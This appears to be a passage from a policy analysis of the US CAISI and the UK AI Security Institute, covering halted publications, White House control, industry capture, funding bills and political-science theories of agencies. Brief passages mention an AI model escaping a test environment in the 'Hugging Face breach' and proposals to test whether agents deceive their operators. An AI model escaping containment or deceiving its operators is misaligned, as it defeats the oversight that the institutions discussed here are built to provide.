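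Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing. By then the halt was hurting CAISI's public image and leaving committees with fewer recent results to judge the centre by as they considered how much work to give it. Legislators can request private briefings, but researchers outside government can't check what legislators are told in them.

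UK AISI kept publishing throughout this period. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Developers sometimes report such findings in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

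This comparison is useful because a developer has little reason to invent flaws in its own product. CAISI may still have found flaws that don't appear in the cards, since developers decide what goes in them and CAISI may have reported its findings privately. But the British institute still gets the credit, and CAISI's technical reputation now depends more on what companies and unnamed officials choose to say about it.

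An agency can often publish its method and main result while withholding the details that would help an attacker. It can also announce in advance when it will withhold a report and for how long. A rule like that would not have stopped the White House from silencing CAISI, but Congress would have noticed the change sooner.

### Arm's length or close to the head of government

CAISI still formally belongs to NIST, but the White House has become more involved in running it. According to CNA, The Information reported in October 2026 that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the centre. The administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Department of Commerce.

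The Associated Press then reported that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions on subjects such as biological weapons, and that officials might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, saw a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security issue, and warned that secrecy could lead to neglect of risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

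This concern fits CAISI's recent history. The White House had already removed a director, and its officials had stopped the centre's reports and made it withdraw an announcement. Informal reporting can also make oversight harder. A congressional committee can ask for a formal report that CAISI gave to the Commerce Secretary and compare it with what the White House did, but a phone call between a tester and a White House aide may leave no record of what the tester found or who asked for a softer version.

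Supporters of the move argue that a distant agency gets ignored, and good evidence supports this too. In June the Department of Commerce blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before, and that Fall received a briefing on its abilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the President, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect. NDTV reports that the White House also left CAISI off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a programme it launched in July to coordinate reports of software flaws across agencies.

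CAISI's staff might have had more influence if they had taken part in the discussions. The Associated Press notes that a closer relationship could also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Jade Leung's double role in Britain illustrates how access can help an agency.

So far, there is more evidence of damage than of benefit. The halt in reports and the removal of Burns did visible harm, while no decision is known to have changed because CAISI moved closer to the White House. This could change, since the new arrangement is only weeks old and private advice would leave little trace. However, most of the damage happened while CAISI was still formally inside NIST, which suggests that its place there gave it little protection.

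Relying on a powerful individual is also risky. The administration replaced Cairncross in November, weeks after the plan to have CAISI officials report to him became public. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that he had clashed with other officials and with technology executives over how to oversee leading models. The new National Cyber Director, Kirsten Davies, may continue the arrangement or prefer other testers. An agency that has earned the trust of several departments is less exposed to such changes.

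Some members of Congress already prefer a different agency. A bill introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the Department of Commerce would write the regulations, but the NSA would do the reviews. The sponsors may want testers who are used to handling classified information, and don't necessarily distrust CAISI. If the bill passed, though, CAISI would lose a central part of its work to an agency with an older reputation in security.

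UK AISI has also moved closer to the head of government, with different results so far. The government announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, the institute kept publishing, and Burnham asked it to publish the letter he quoted to MPs. These differences probably matter more than how close the institute is to the prime minister. But Burnham agrees with the institute's warnings, so its independence will face a harder test when it finds something a prime minister would rather not hear, such as a serious flaw in a model the government has just bought.

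An agency can make political pressure easier to detect by recording its findings separately from the decisions that follow. In 2016 the head of the FDA's drug review centre overruled staff reviewers and approved a drug for muscular dystrophy despite limited evidence that it worked, according to Asterisk. Critics could attack the decision because they knew the reviewers had disagreed. If CAISI's findings and the White House's decision reach the public as a single announcement, outsiders won't be able to tell them apart.

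### Dependence on the companies

Carpenter's question of whether an agency has been captured is especially hard for AI testers to answer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI has been highly effective, but they regard its reliance on the goodwill of a few developers as a weakness. A tester who wants access to a company's next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, even if nobody at the company asks for this.

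Industry fees created a similar problem for the FDA. In 1992 it began charging companies to review their drug applications. The fees paid for faster reviews and many more staff, but also led people to suspect that the FDA was beholden to the industry. In 2004 it was slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx was causing heart attacks and strokes. The share of Americans who thought it was doing a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. The former official who reviewed Carpenter's book nevertheless thinks that the modern FDA is far better than the one people admired in the 1970s, partly because of the fees.

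Developers' support for CAISI may also reflect either its expertise or their own interests. OpenAI argued in June that the centre should have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised its testing. Lehane is well placed to judge, since CAISI tests OpenAI's models. But OpenAI may also prefer a voluntary tester that it knows to a security agency that could hold up a release. A company's praise would be more convincing if CAISI's tests had also required it to make an expensive fix.

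Private evaluators don't solve the problem. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit these firms' access and ignore their results. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing would play if companies relied on their own evaluators. NDTV reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an independent, industry-led body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. That body could take over some of CAISI's work and would raise the same question about whom it served.

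There is no public evidence that a company has made UK AISI change a finding. The institute has published unwelcome results, such as the weaknesses it found in every system it tested. But capture would be hard to see from outside. The signs would be a report that was delayed or softened after the developer read a draft, or a dangerous ability that the institute knew about and left out.

UK AISI could make these signs easier to look for by publishing the terms of its agreements with developers, including whether they can comment on reports or delay them. It could also test the released version of each model and compare it with the one the company supplied in advance. Developers might object to some of this, and the institute would have to decide how much access it was willing to risk losing. If it can't publish a result without a company's permission, it should at least tell ministers about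 the restriction when it briefs them.

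## Forming coalitions to win a legal mandate and a budget

A statute setting out CAISI's duties would have made it harder for the White House to interfere with the centre in 2026, and a bigger budget would have made the centre harder to ignore. Only Congress can pass such a statute or approve a bigger budget, and CAISI's staff are not allowed to campaign for either.

The Anti-Lobbying Act bars federal officials from spending public money on campaigns that urge people to press Congress about a bill. Rules on clearance and budget requests also limit what officials can volunteer to a committee. If CAISI's testers think their budget is a tenth of what it should be, a company, a campaign group or a member of Congress has to make the case for more money. British officials have no more freedom. A UK AISI scientist who privately urged members of the House of Lords to back an amendment that ministers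 opposed would be breaching a civil servant's duty to serve the government of the day.

### What an advocacy coalition is

The best-known account of how outsiders and officials work together is *Policy Change and Learning* (1993), by the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith. They argued that people who try to shape a policy over a decade or more form advocacy coalitions, whose members share basic beliefs about the subject and coordinate what they do. A coalition can include officials, legislators, companies, campaigners, researchers and journalists.

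Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith sorted those beliefs by how hard they are to change. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how much to trust markets. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one subject, for example by holding that the government should be able to block a dangerous AI model. Secondary beliefs concern the details, such as which office does the testing and what it costs. Coalitions readily bargain over details but seldom give up their policy core beliefs. Large policy changes therefore usually need an outside shock, such as an election or a disaster, that one side can exploit. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also expected agency officials to take more moderate positions than the interest groups on their side.

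CAISI's supporters only partly fit this description. They agree that Congress should write the centre into law, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release, a question closer to the policy core. Political scientists call this kind of alliance a coalition of convenience. It can pass a modest bill quickly but may split when someone proposes a stronger one.

### Who wants CAISI in law

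AI developers already work with CAISI. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to voluntary tests of unreleased models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. A developer can reasonably prefer a familiar tester with no power to delay releases over a new regulator or a security agency.

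Some developers say they would accept mandatory rules. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules with independent assessments, aimed at the biggest companies. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that rich companies can absorb the cost of compulsory testing far more easily than small ones, so OpenAI may sincerely support such rules and also benefit from them.

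Companies that buy AI also have a reason to support CAISI, because its tests could help them choose products. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) compares CAISI to NIST's facial recognition programme, which since 2017 has ranked algorithms by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races. Buyers use those rankings to choose a product. A hospital or a bank could use CAISI's tests of general-purpose models in the same way, provided that CAISI publishes the results.

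NIST also gave many organisations a stake in the centre. In February 2024 the Commerce Department set up a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups to help develop the centre's guidelines. Agencies that can't lobby can still run open working groups like this one. Its purpose was technical, but it also meant that hundreds of organisations already knew what the centre did when it needed support in Congress.

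Safety campaigners want a tester that doesn't depend on developers for its conclusions, and some hope that a voluntary centre will lead to compulsory tests. Republican supporters tend to talk about competition with China and American leadership in standards, while Democrats talk more about catastrophic risk. The coalition also includes the White House, whose science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has backed both a statute and more money.

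### The attempts from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators proposed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the institute into law. According to MeriTalk, the Senate Commerce Committee advanced the bill by voice vote. That September, the House science committee approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues to establish and fund the institute.

In October more than 60 companies, universities and non-profit groups wrote to congressional leaders asking them to pass the bills before the end of the year. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organised the letter with Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Lockheed Martin and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. The committees had already voted on the bills, so the letter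 was not the reason they existed. The signatories wanted Congress to give them floor time.

The effort to give the institute a legal mandate failed. Many Republicans saw the institute as part of President Biden's executive order on AI, which their 2024 platform promised to repeal. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, had argued publicly that Biden's approach would hold back American companies. The committee's bill also included a Cruz amendment restricting federal policies on equity in AI, which gave Democrats a reason to dislike a bill they had backed. After the November election, Republicans could expect to control the White House and both chambers within weeks, so they had little reason to hurry. The bills lapsed in January 2025 without a floor vote.

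Obernolte promised in February 2025 to try again. The Commerce Secretary's decision in June to rename the institute and rewrite its tasks probably helped the effort more than anything else that year. Safety campaigners had reason to dislike the new tasks, but Republicans who had objected to the institute as a Biden creation could now vote for it because the Trump administration had remade it.

On 26 February 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, two Democrats and two Republicans, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill gives each party something. NIST would develop cybersecurity toolkits and ways to detect and watermark AI-generated content, and agencies would publish at least 20 datasets for AI research. The bill would exclude China from international standards coalitions unless it met trade conditions. The Government Accountability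 Office would look for federal regulations that hinder AI. The bill's standards would be voluntary.

The draft Great American AI Act followed on 4 June, two days after the President's order on voluntary testing. FedScoop reports that it ran to nearly 270 pages and combined a statute for CAISI with limits on state AI laws, penalties for using AI to impersonate officials, and a duty on large developers to report critical safety incidents. Combining these measures can attract support from people who don't care about CAISI, but the bill can also fail because of provisions unrelated to it.

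Obernolte also pursued a simpler bill alongside the larger package. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, which would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill does not make testing compulsory, and it leaves the dispute over state laws to that package.

The committee was unanimous partly because of what it left out that day. Roll Call reports that Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned to amend another bill on the agenda to include a provision on measuring data centres' energy and water use. She told the committee that the majority had "threatened to pull the bill" if she offered the amendment, and she didn't. The chairman, Brian Babin, replied that he encouraged debate but that nobody should assume the committee would take up an idea. The dispute did not concern CAISI, but a unanimous committee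 vote can result from bargaining beforehand, and the unanimity may not survive a debate on the House floor.

### Ten, twenty or a hundred million dollars

CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year, but only from 2027 to 2029.

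When Congress authorises money for an agency, it permits spending up to a certain amount, but the appropriations committees decide each year how much the agency actually gets. A centre with an authorisation of $100 million could still receive $10 million. The authorised figure matters mainly because supporters can cite it when appropriators set the budget.

At the June meeting Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He told the committee that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Babin wanted more funding too, but didn't want it to "undermine future progress on the bill", which suggests he expected trouble over the cost on the House floor. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would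 have supported the increase and looked forward to settling the right number with Babin.

CAISI may not volunteer a cost estimate, but a committee could ask it how much it would cost to test every major American model before release, with separate figures for staff and computing.

The sums are small for the work involved. If an experienced tester costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would pay for 25 testers and leave nothing for computing. That day the committee also advanced bills that would have NIST write guidelines on using federal data to train AI, run a pilot on documenting models, and set up a voluntary programme to track AI flaws. New legal duties can leave an agency weaker if it doesn't get the money to carry them out.

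The Associated Press reports that UK AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's, which would put it at around $80 million a year. On that basis, H.R. 9363 would raise CAISI's budget to roughly a quarter of UK AISI's, and Obernolte's amendment would have raised it above UK AISI's budget at the time.

### Which agency would get the power

By the end of 2026, members of Congress had proposed several agencies, not only CAISI, for the main role in AI oversight.

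| Proposal | Agency | What the agency could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | CAISI | Carry on voluntary testing and standards work, with a basis in law and up to $20 million a year | Approved unanimously in committee on 25 June; no floor vote known |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | CAISI, in the June draft from which the bill grew | Write voluntary standards and evaluate models, while developers report serious incidents to the government | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it; its Republican sponsor has not backed the changes |
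| American AI Security Act | NSA | Review powerful models before release for 30 days, extendable by 30 | Introduced on 10 November; with two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Department of Homeland Security | Order a developer to slow or shut down a system after an incident | With the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | NIST | Set safety standards that developers must meet, with continuous testing and audits | Principles only; no bill text |

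The American AI Security Act would come closest to requiring a licence. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the NSA its model and information about training, safety tests and release plans. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed reviewer would lose its power to hold up a release. The bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argues that private testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, so its agency NIST could influence which models are covered.

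Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would cover only AI systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. Systems that an operator offers to others would also need to have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Developers would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut a system down. Defying an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

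Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not cover that breach. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. An experienced tester reading the draft could have spotted this gap, and technical assistance is meant to catch such flaws. But the drafters may have excluded tests deliberately, so that companies would not stop running them.

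Cantwell's framework, published in October, would divide the testing among different groups. An aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that national security experts might test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside firms might test whether agents deceive their operators. NIST would write the standards and independent auditors would check compliance. CAISI might do some of the testing, or its main job might become writing standards for other testers.

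Eight months earlier, Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill with voluntary standards. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would point to the shock in between, the Hugging Face breach, which showed that escape from a test environment could happen. The framework lists such an escape as a risk that NIST's standards must address. Alternatively, Cantwell may have accepted voluntary standards in February to win Republican co-sponsors, and by October she was setting out her own party's position a month before an election. Either way, the shock increased demand both for CAISI's knowledge and for agencies with powers that CAISI lacks.

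### State laws as the price of a deal

Many Republicans and developers want an end to differing state laws in return for federal rules. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of the most advanced models, but would still have let them regulate models after release and pass general laws that also affect AI. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored it, argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China.

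The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois cover the same subjects. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version that would override only weaker state laws. Lawyers call the first approach a ceiling and the second a floor. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a ceiling, and he is drafting his own bill with a floor.

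The dispute could stop a package that includes CAISI's statute from passing. A floor would please states and safety groups, but developers would lose much of what they hoped to gain, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. A ceiling would please developers but not states and safety groups. Supporters who care mostly about CAISI therefore have good reason to keep H.R. 9363 separate.

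### After the midterm elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the next House. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapses and must be reintroduced. Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before then. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November, so the bill will have a well-placed sponsor next year if it fails now.

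The election makes the House more likely to pass compulsory testing, but Republican senators or the President could still block a bill. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Democrats would then get a bill closer to what they want, but they would lose the support of the Republican who has done most for CAISI. A voluntary centre with a modest budget remains the easiest option for both parties to agree on.

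Competition between committees could also decide which agency wins a mandate. The science committee oversees NIST and has backed CAISI, while the Kill Switch Act is with the committee that oversees Homeland Security. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a single select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. If they succeed, each committee may keep promoting the agency it knows best. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties, might help the committees agree. Its co-chairs include Moran, the Kill Switch Act's Republican sponsor.

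It makes sense for an agency to be useful to more than one committee. If the NSA or Homeland Security gets the legal power, it will still need tests and definitions, which CAISI could supply.

### The British choice

UK AISI has found it easier to get money. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for it and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, the £120 million would come to £40 million a year. No committee had to vote to authorise the institute first. It has more than 100 technical specialists, by Narayan's count, and supporters in several parties. In a Lords debate that June, a minister "heartily" agreed with Conservative and crossbench peers who had praised it, according to Parallel Parliament.

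The AI Security Institute's legal position has barely changed. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records that in January 2025 the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised a consultation shortly. The campaign group ControlAI also interprets the government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan as a promise to turn the institute into a statutory body. That July an MP asked whether ministers planned to give it statutory powers. Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and made no commitment. By August 2026 Narayan was willing to consider compulsory testing if it would help keep the public safe, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

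People who want a stronger law disagree about which body should hold the power. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and engineer, tabled three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to give it to UK AISI, and Mondaq links them to the Hugging Face breach. One, on UK Parliament's list, would have named the institute beside the Information Commission in a clause on digital service providers' duties. It would probably have required those companies to take account of the institute's guidance as well as the Commission's, which is a much weaker power than an inspector's. ControlAI would go much further and have the institute license developers.

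The institute has been wary of that kind of role. In 2024 it stated that it would not "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'" or take responsibility for release decisions, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. It had good reason to be wary, because its tests can find dangerous abilities but can't prove there are none, and a developer could use a certificate as a defence after an accident.

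The other option is a separate regulator that the institute advises. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, makes the fullest case for this. It identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including no legal power to obtain models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. The committee praises the institute but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

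SCL, a society for technology lawyers, summarises the committee's proposed division of work:

- Ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide which risks society should accept.
- UK AISI supplies the technical evidence for those decisions.
- The regulator enforces them. It could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* also calls for a single AI regulator, but its concern is people's rights when AI helps make decisions about them.

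Ministers have so far chosen neither option. They resisted a single regulator during the debates on the cyber bill, and their October clause gave new powers to the government instead. The Prime Minister's pledges of 30 November call for developers to work with the institute voluntarily.

### Would powers cost an adviser its access and candour?

The usual argument against making UK AISI a regulator is that developers cooperate because it can't punish them. If it could, they might withhold their models, and their engineers might stop talking freely to its testers. The evidence for these two claims differs.

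The claim about access is weak. The institute's lack of powers did not protect its access in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, a month after Narayan had described early access as "really, really unique". Computer Weekly reports that MPs were worried in 2024 by reports that the institute could not get some models that developers had agreed to share. Developers also deal with regulators that have legal powers. The Information Commissioner's Office, which can fine companies, told Reuters that it regularly engages with OpenAI and Anthropic as part of its supervision.

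A legal right of access would not solve everything, since the US government could still tell companies not to comply and developers could delay British releases. The US drug regulator gets companies' data because no drug company is willing to lose the American market. Britain's market is much smaller, so there is reason to doubt how much any British body, including UK AISI, could demand.

The claim about candour is stronger. Even a law that makes a company hand over a model can't easily make an engineer mention an odd result that nobody has asked about. The best-known evidence comes from American aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend pilots' licences, invited pilots to report their own near misses. It soon concluded that they would be more open with another organisation, and in 1976 it handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power over pilots and still runs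 the scheme today. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator agrees not to use them for punishment except in cases such as crimes and accidents.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has similarly promised to seek a hacked company's consent before giving the Information Commissioner's Office any information the company shared in confidence. Companies can therefore ask for help without reporting themselves to a regulator.

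These examples support the committee's preference for a separate regulator, but separation alone would not be enough. If UK AISI passed everything it learned to the regulator, developers would treat the two as one body, so the law would also have to limit how the regulator could use the information. Australia is considering such a rule. Its government announced in November that it would make safety requirements mandatory for frontier developers, with a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee then recommended that regulators should not be able to impose penalties using certain information that companies must report, though they could still investigate independently. The Australian committee also wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside the companies, so it evidently thinks close access and enforcement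 can coexist.

Limits on penalties should not stop UK AISI from warning the regulator. If its testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator would need to know that day. The law could let the institute report any serious danger and let the regulator stop the release, while barring fines based on information the company had volunteered.

Regulatory powers would also make the institute more cautious about what it publishes. A regulator's findings have to survive a challenge in court, so its lawyers would want firm evidence before it published anything. The directors' letter to Andy Burnham warned of a danger they were "highly uncertain" about. An adviser can send a letter like that much more easily than a body about to order a company to stop training a model.

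A separate regulator would need staff who could understand test results and argue with developers about them, and the obvious place to find them is UK AISI. The committee warns in its report that the institute's access to talent needs protecting. If ministers set up a regulator without a larger pool of testers, it could weaken the institute by hiring its staff while still depending on its advice. Some of the £120 million could go towards training more testers before any bill passes.

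## Why agency influence differs between the United States and the United Kingdom

CAISI's supporters have spent more than two years trying to get it a statute and a larger budget. Meanwhile, British ministers have increased UK AISI's funding without asking Parliament to decide whether the institute should exist. Political scientists explain differences like this mainly by how each country divides power. Most of their work concerns regulators and welfare programmes rather than advisory agencies, but it leads to several predictions about technical agencies. The record since 2023 is long enough to test them roughly.

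### Why American agencies have so many rules

*The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government* (Moe and Caldwell, 1994) compares presidential and parliamentary government, using the United States and Britain as the respective models. *Design and Timing in Bureaucratic Reform in Presidential vs Parliamentary System* (Altintas and Marin, 2004) describes Moe and Caldwell's argument in detail.

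In the United States, a group that wins a fight over an agency knows that its opponents may be running the agency a few years later. To protect its victory, it writes detailed instructions and procedures into the law, or puts the agency in a "safe location" where opponents will find it harder to change. The losing side can often block the bill, so it gets to add restrictions of its own. Moe concluded in 1989 that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective" (quoted on adambrown.info). But the rules tend to last, because those who can block a bill can also block its repeal.

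H.R. 9363, the bill to write CAISI into law, is a mild example. It would protect the centre but also cap the number of technical experts it could hire. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have also considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety.

A British government with a Commons majority can pass most of the laws it wants, and a later majority government can replace them. Detailed legislation therefore does less to protect a policy, and governments have less reason to use it to constrain an agency. The agency has fewer rules and clearer orders, but its position is never secure. Governments that want a policy to outlast them rely on informal methods, such as building a reputation or winning over potential opponents.

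*Constraining a Shadowy Future* amends this account by arguing that governments pass general laws on agency decision-making when they might soon lose power. Single-party governments in Greece, Portugal, Romania, Spain and Sweden have passed such laws, but Britain has none. Its Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute eight months before an election that most forecasters expected it to lose, and did not establish the institute in law. Labour kept the institute after winning, so the Conservatives may have seen no need to protect it.

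Altintas and Marin treat Moe and Caldwell's theory as a baseline, because presidential and parliamentary systems vary so much. They argue that Latin American presidents with strong decree powers can easily undo their predecessors' agencies, while coalition governments in south-eastern Europe find this harder because several parties must agree. If they are right, the number of people who can block a change matters more than whether the country has a president. Hardly anyone can block an American president's executive order, so American directives should be about as easy to reverse as a British minister's decisions.

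### When legislators write long laws

*Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy* (Huber, Shipan and Pfahler, 2001) examines why some legislatures give officials precise instructions and others write vague laws. The American states suit this question because they have similar constitutions but differ in party control and in how well they pay legislators. The researchers counted the words that 48 states added in 1995 and 1996 to their laws on medical care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. South Dakota added 216 words and California added 277,496.

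They treated a longer law as one that leaves officials less discretion. Alaska, for example, used about 600 words to tell its health department to design at least two managed care pilot projects. Massachusetts used more than 3,000 words for a similar task, and specified who should enrol, how the agency should enrol them and where clinics should be.

Huber and colleagues expected four things to affect the length of these laws:

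- Conflict: legislators want more detail when they distrust the agency, usually because the other party holds the governorship.
- Bargaining: detail is harder to agree on when different parties control the two chambers.
- Capacity: legislators need the time and knowledge to write it. The study used their pay as a measure of this.
- Alternatives: a legislature that can veto an agency's rules later has less need to write everything into the law.

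The results outside the South mostly supported all four. Where legislators earned more than about $11,000 a year, laws were longer when the governor's opponents controlled both chambers than under one-party government, and the difference grew with pay. On the study's main estimates, an opposition-controlled legislature that paid its members $30,000 would write about 43,000 extra words, or about 17,000 if it could also veto agency rules. The South showed no such pattern, possibly because southern Democrats and Republicans disagreed less.

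States with more competitive parties did not write longer laws, which counts against Moe's emphasis on the fear of losing office. But Moe thinks all politicians face this uncertainty, so comparing states may not be a fair test. The study used staff pay to measure how professional a bureaucracy was, and legislatures did not leave more to health departments with better-paid staff. This fits poorly with Carpenter's view that politicians defer to agencies with a good reputation, although pay is a crude measure of reputation.

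*Deliberate Discretion?* (Huber and Shipan, 2002) extends the theory to 19 parliamentary democracies. These countries had no shared programme like Medicaid, so the comparison is less direct. The book contrasts a precise Irish law against sexual harassment with a vaguer German one. Ireland and Germany both have parliamentary governments, so their system of government can't explain the difference. In Huber and Shipan's theory, the gap between politicians' aims and officials' aims matters more.

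Word counts are an imperfect measure of how specific a law is. *Leximetrics (2002)*, another study that used them, notes that a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit is both short and very specific. National drafting habits also affect length. According to *Fragmented Political Structures and Fragmented Law*, the British lawyer William Dale compared Britain's 1956 Copyright Act with the French, Swedish and German equivalents and found that all four had similar rules, but the British wording was much longer and more complex. A long British act may therefore reflect British drafting habits more than distrust of officials.

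Huber and colleagues' results suggest that AI bills in the next Congress should become more specific about what agencies must test, by when, and whom they must tell. From January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers under a Republican president, the situation that produced the longest state laws. Members of Congress are also well paid and have staff. The President can still veto these bills, so they may not become law.

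### What officials think and what they decide alone

Moe, Caldwell, Huber and Shipan mostly study agencies from the politicians' point of view. For *Bureaucrats and Politicians in Western Democracies* (1981), Joel Aberbach, Robert Putnam and Bert Rockman questioned 700 officials and 600 politicians in seven countries, including the United States and Britain. In a later article, Aberbach, Derlien and colleagues found that officials and politicians differed sharply in several European countries, but less so in the United States. European officials tended to see themselves as experts, while politicians were more concerned with causes and the people they served.

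The United States is likely an exception partly because senior officials there can't rely on a single minister to get their proposals through. They need allies in Congress and among interest groups, so they have to think more like politicians.

The interviews are about half a century old, and later researchers have questioned the framework. Baekgaard, Blom-Hansen and Serritzlew (2022), in *How politicians see their relationship with top bureaucrats*, argue that it focuses too much on roles. They surveyed 3,384 local politicians in four countries about seven aspects of the relationship. But local politicians may have a very different relationship with their officials from the one a British minister has with UK AISI.

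*Policy without politicians* (Page, 2012) compares decrees in Britain, France, Germany, Sweden, the United States and the European Union. Decrees are laws that usually do not go through full legislative scrutiny, such as British statutory instruments and American agency regulations. Hogwood (2013) reports in a review that Page examined 52 decrees and found politicians actively involved in 40% of them, more than he had expected.

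Page also found little sign that officials used the other 60% to pursue their own agendas. They generally warned politicians about controversial issues and kept them informed about the rest. In some cases officials had little to decide, because earlier decisions or another authority had already settled the matter. Fifty-two decrees across six jurisdictions are too few to rank the countries, and Page did not claim a predictive theory.

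### Four predictions and the AI record

These theories lead to four predictions about technical agencies.

An American agency probably has to win over more people than a British one, because more people can block what it wants. British advice should become policy faster, since a minister can usually act once colleagues consent, and a new British government should find it easier to reverse what its predecessor did. American influence should be easier to see, because detailed statutes and public disagreements leave more evidence, though Page's work suggests that advice on regulations may be hard to trace in both countries.

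| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American agency needs more supporters | CAISI needs both chambers, and in practice both parties, to get a statute | UK AISI also needed the White House's cooperation to test American models | Right about domestic politics |
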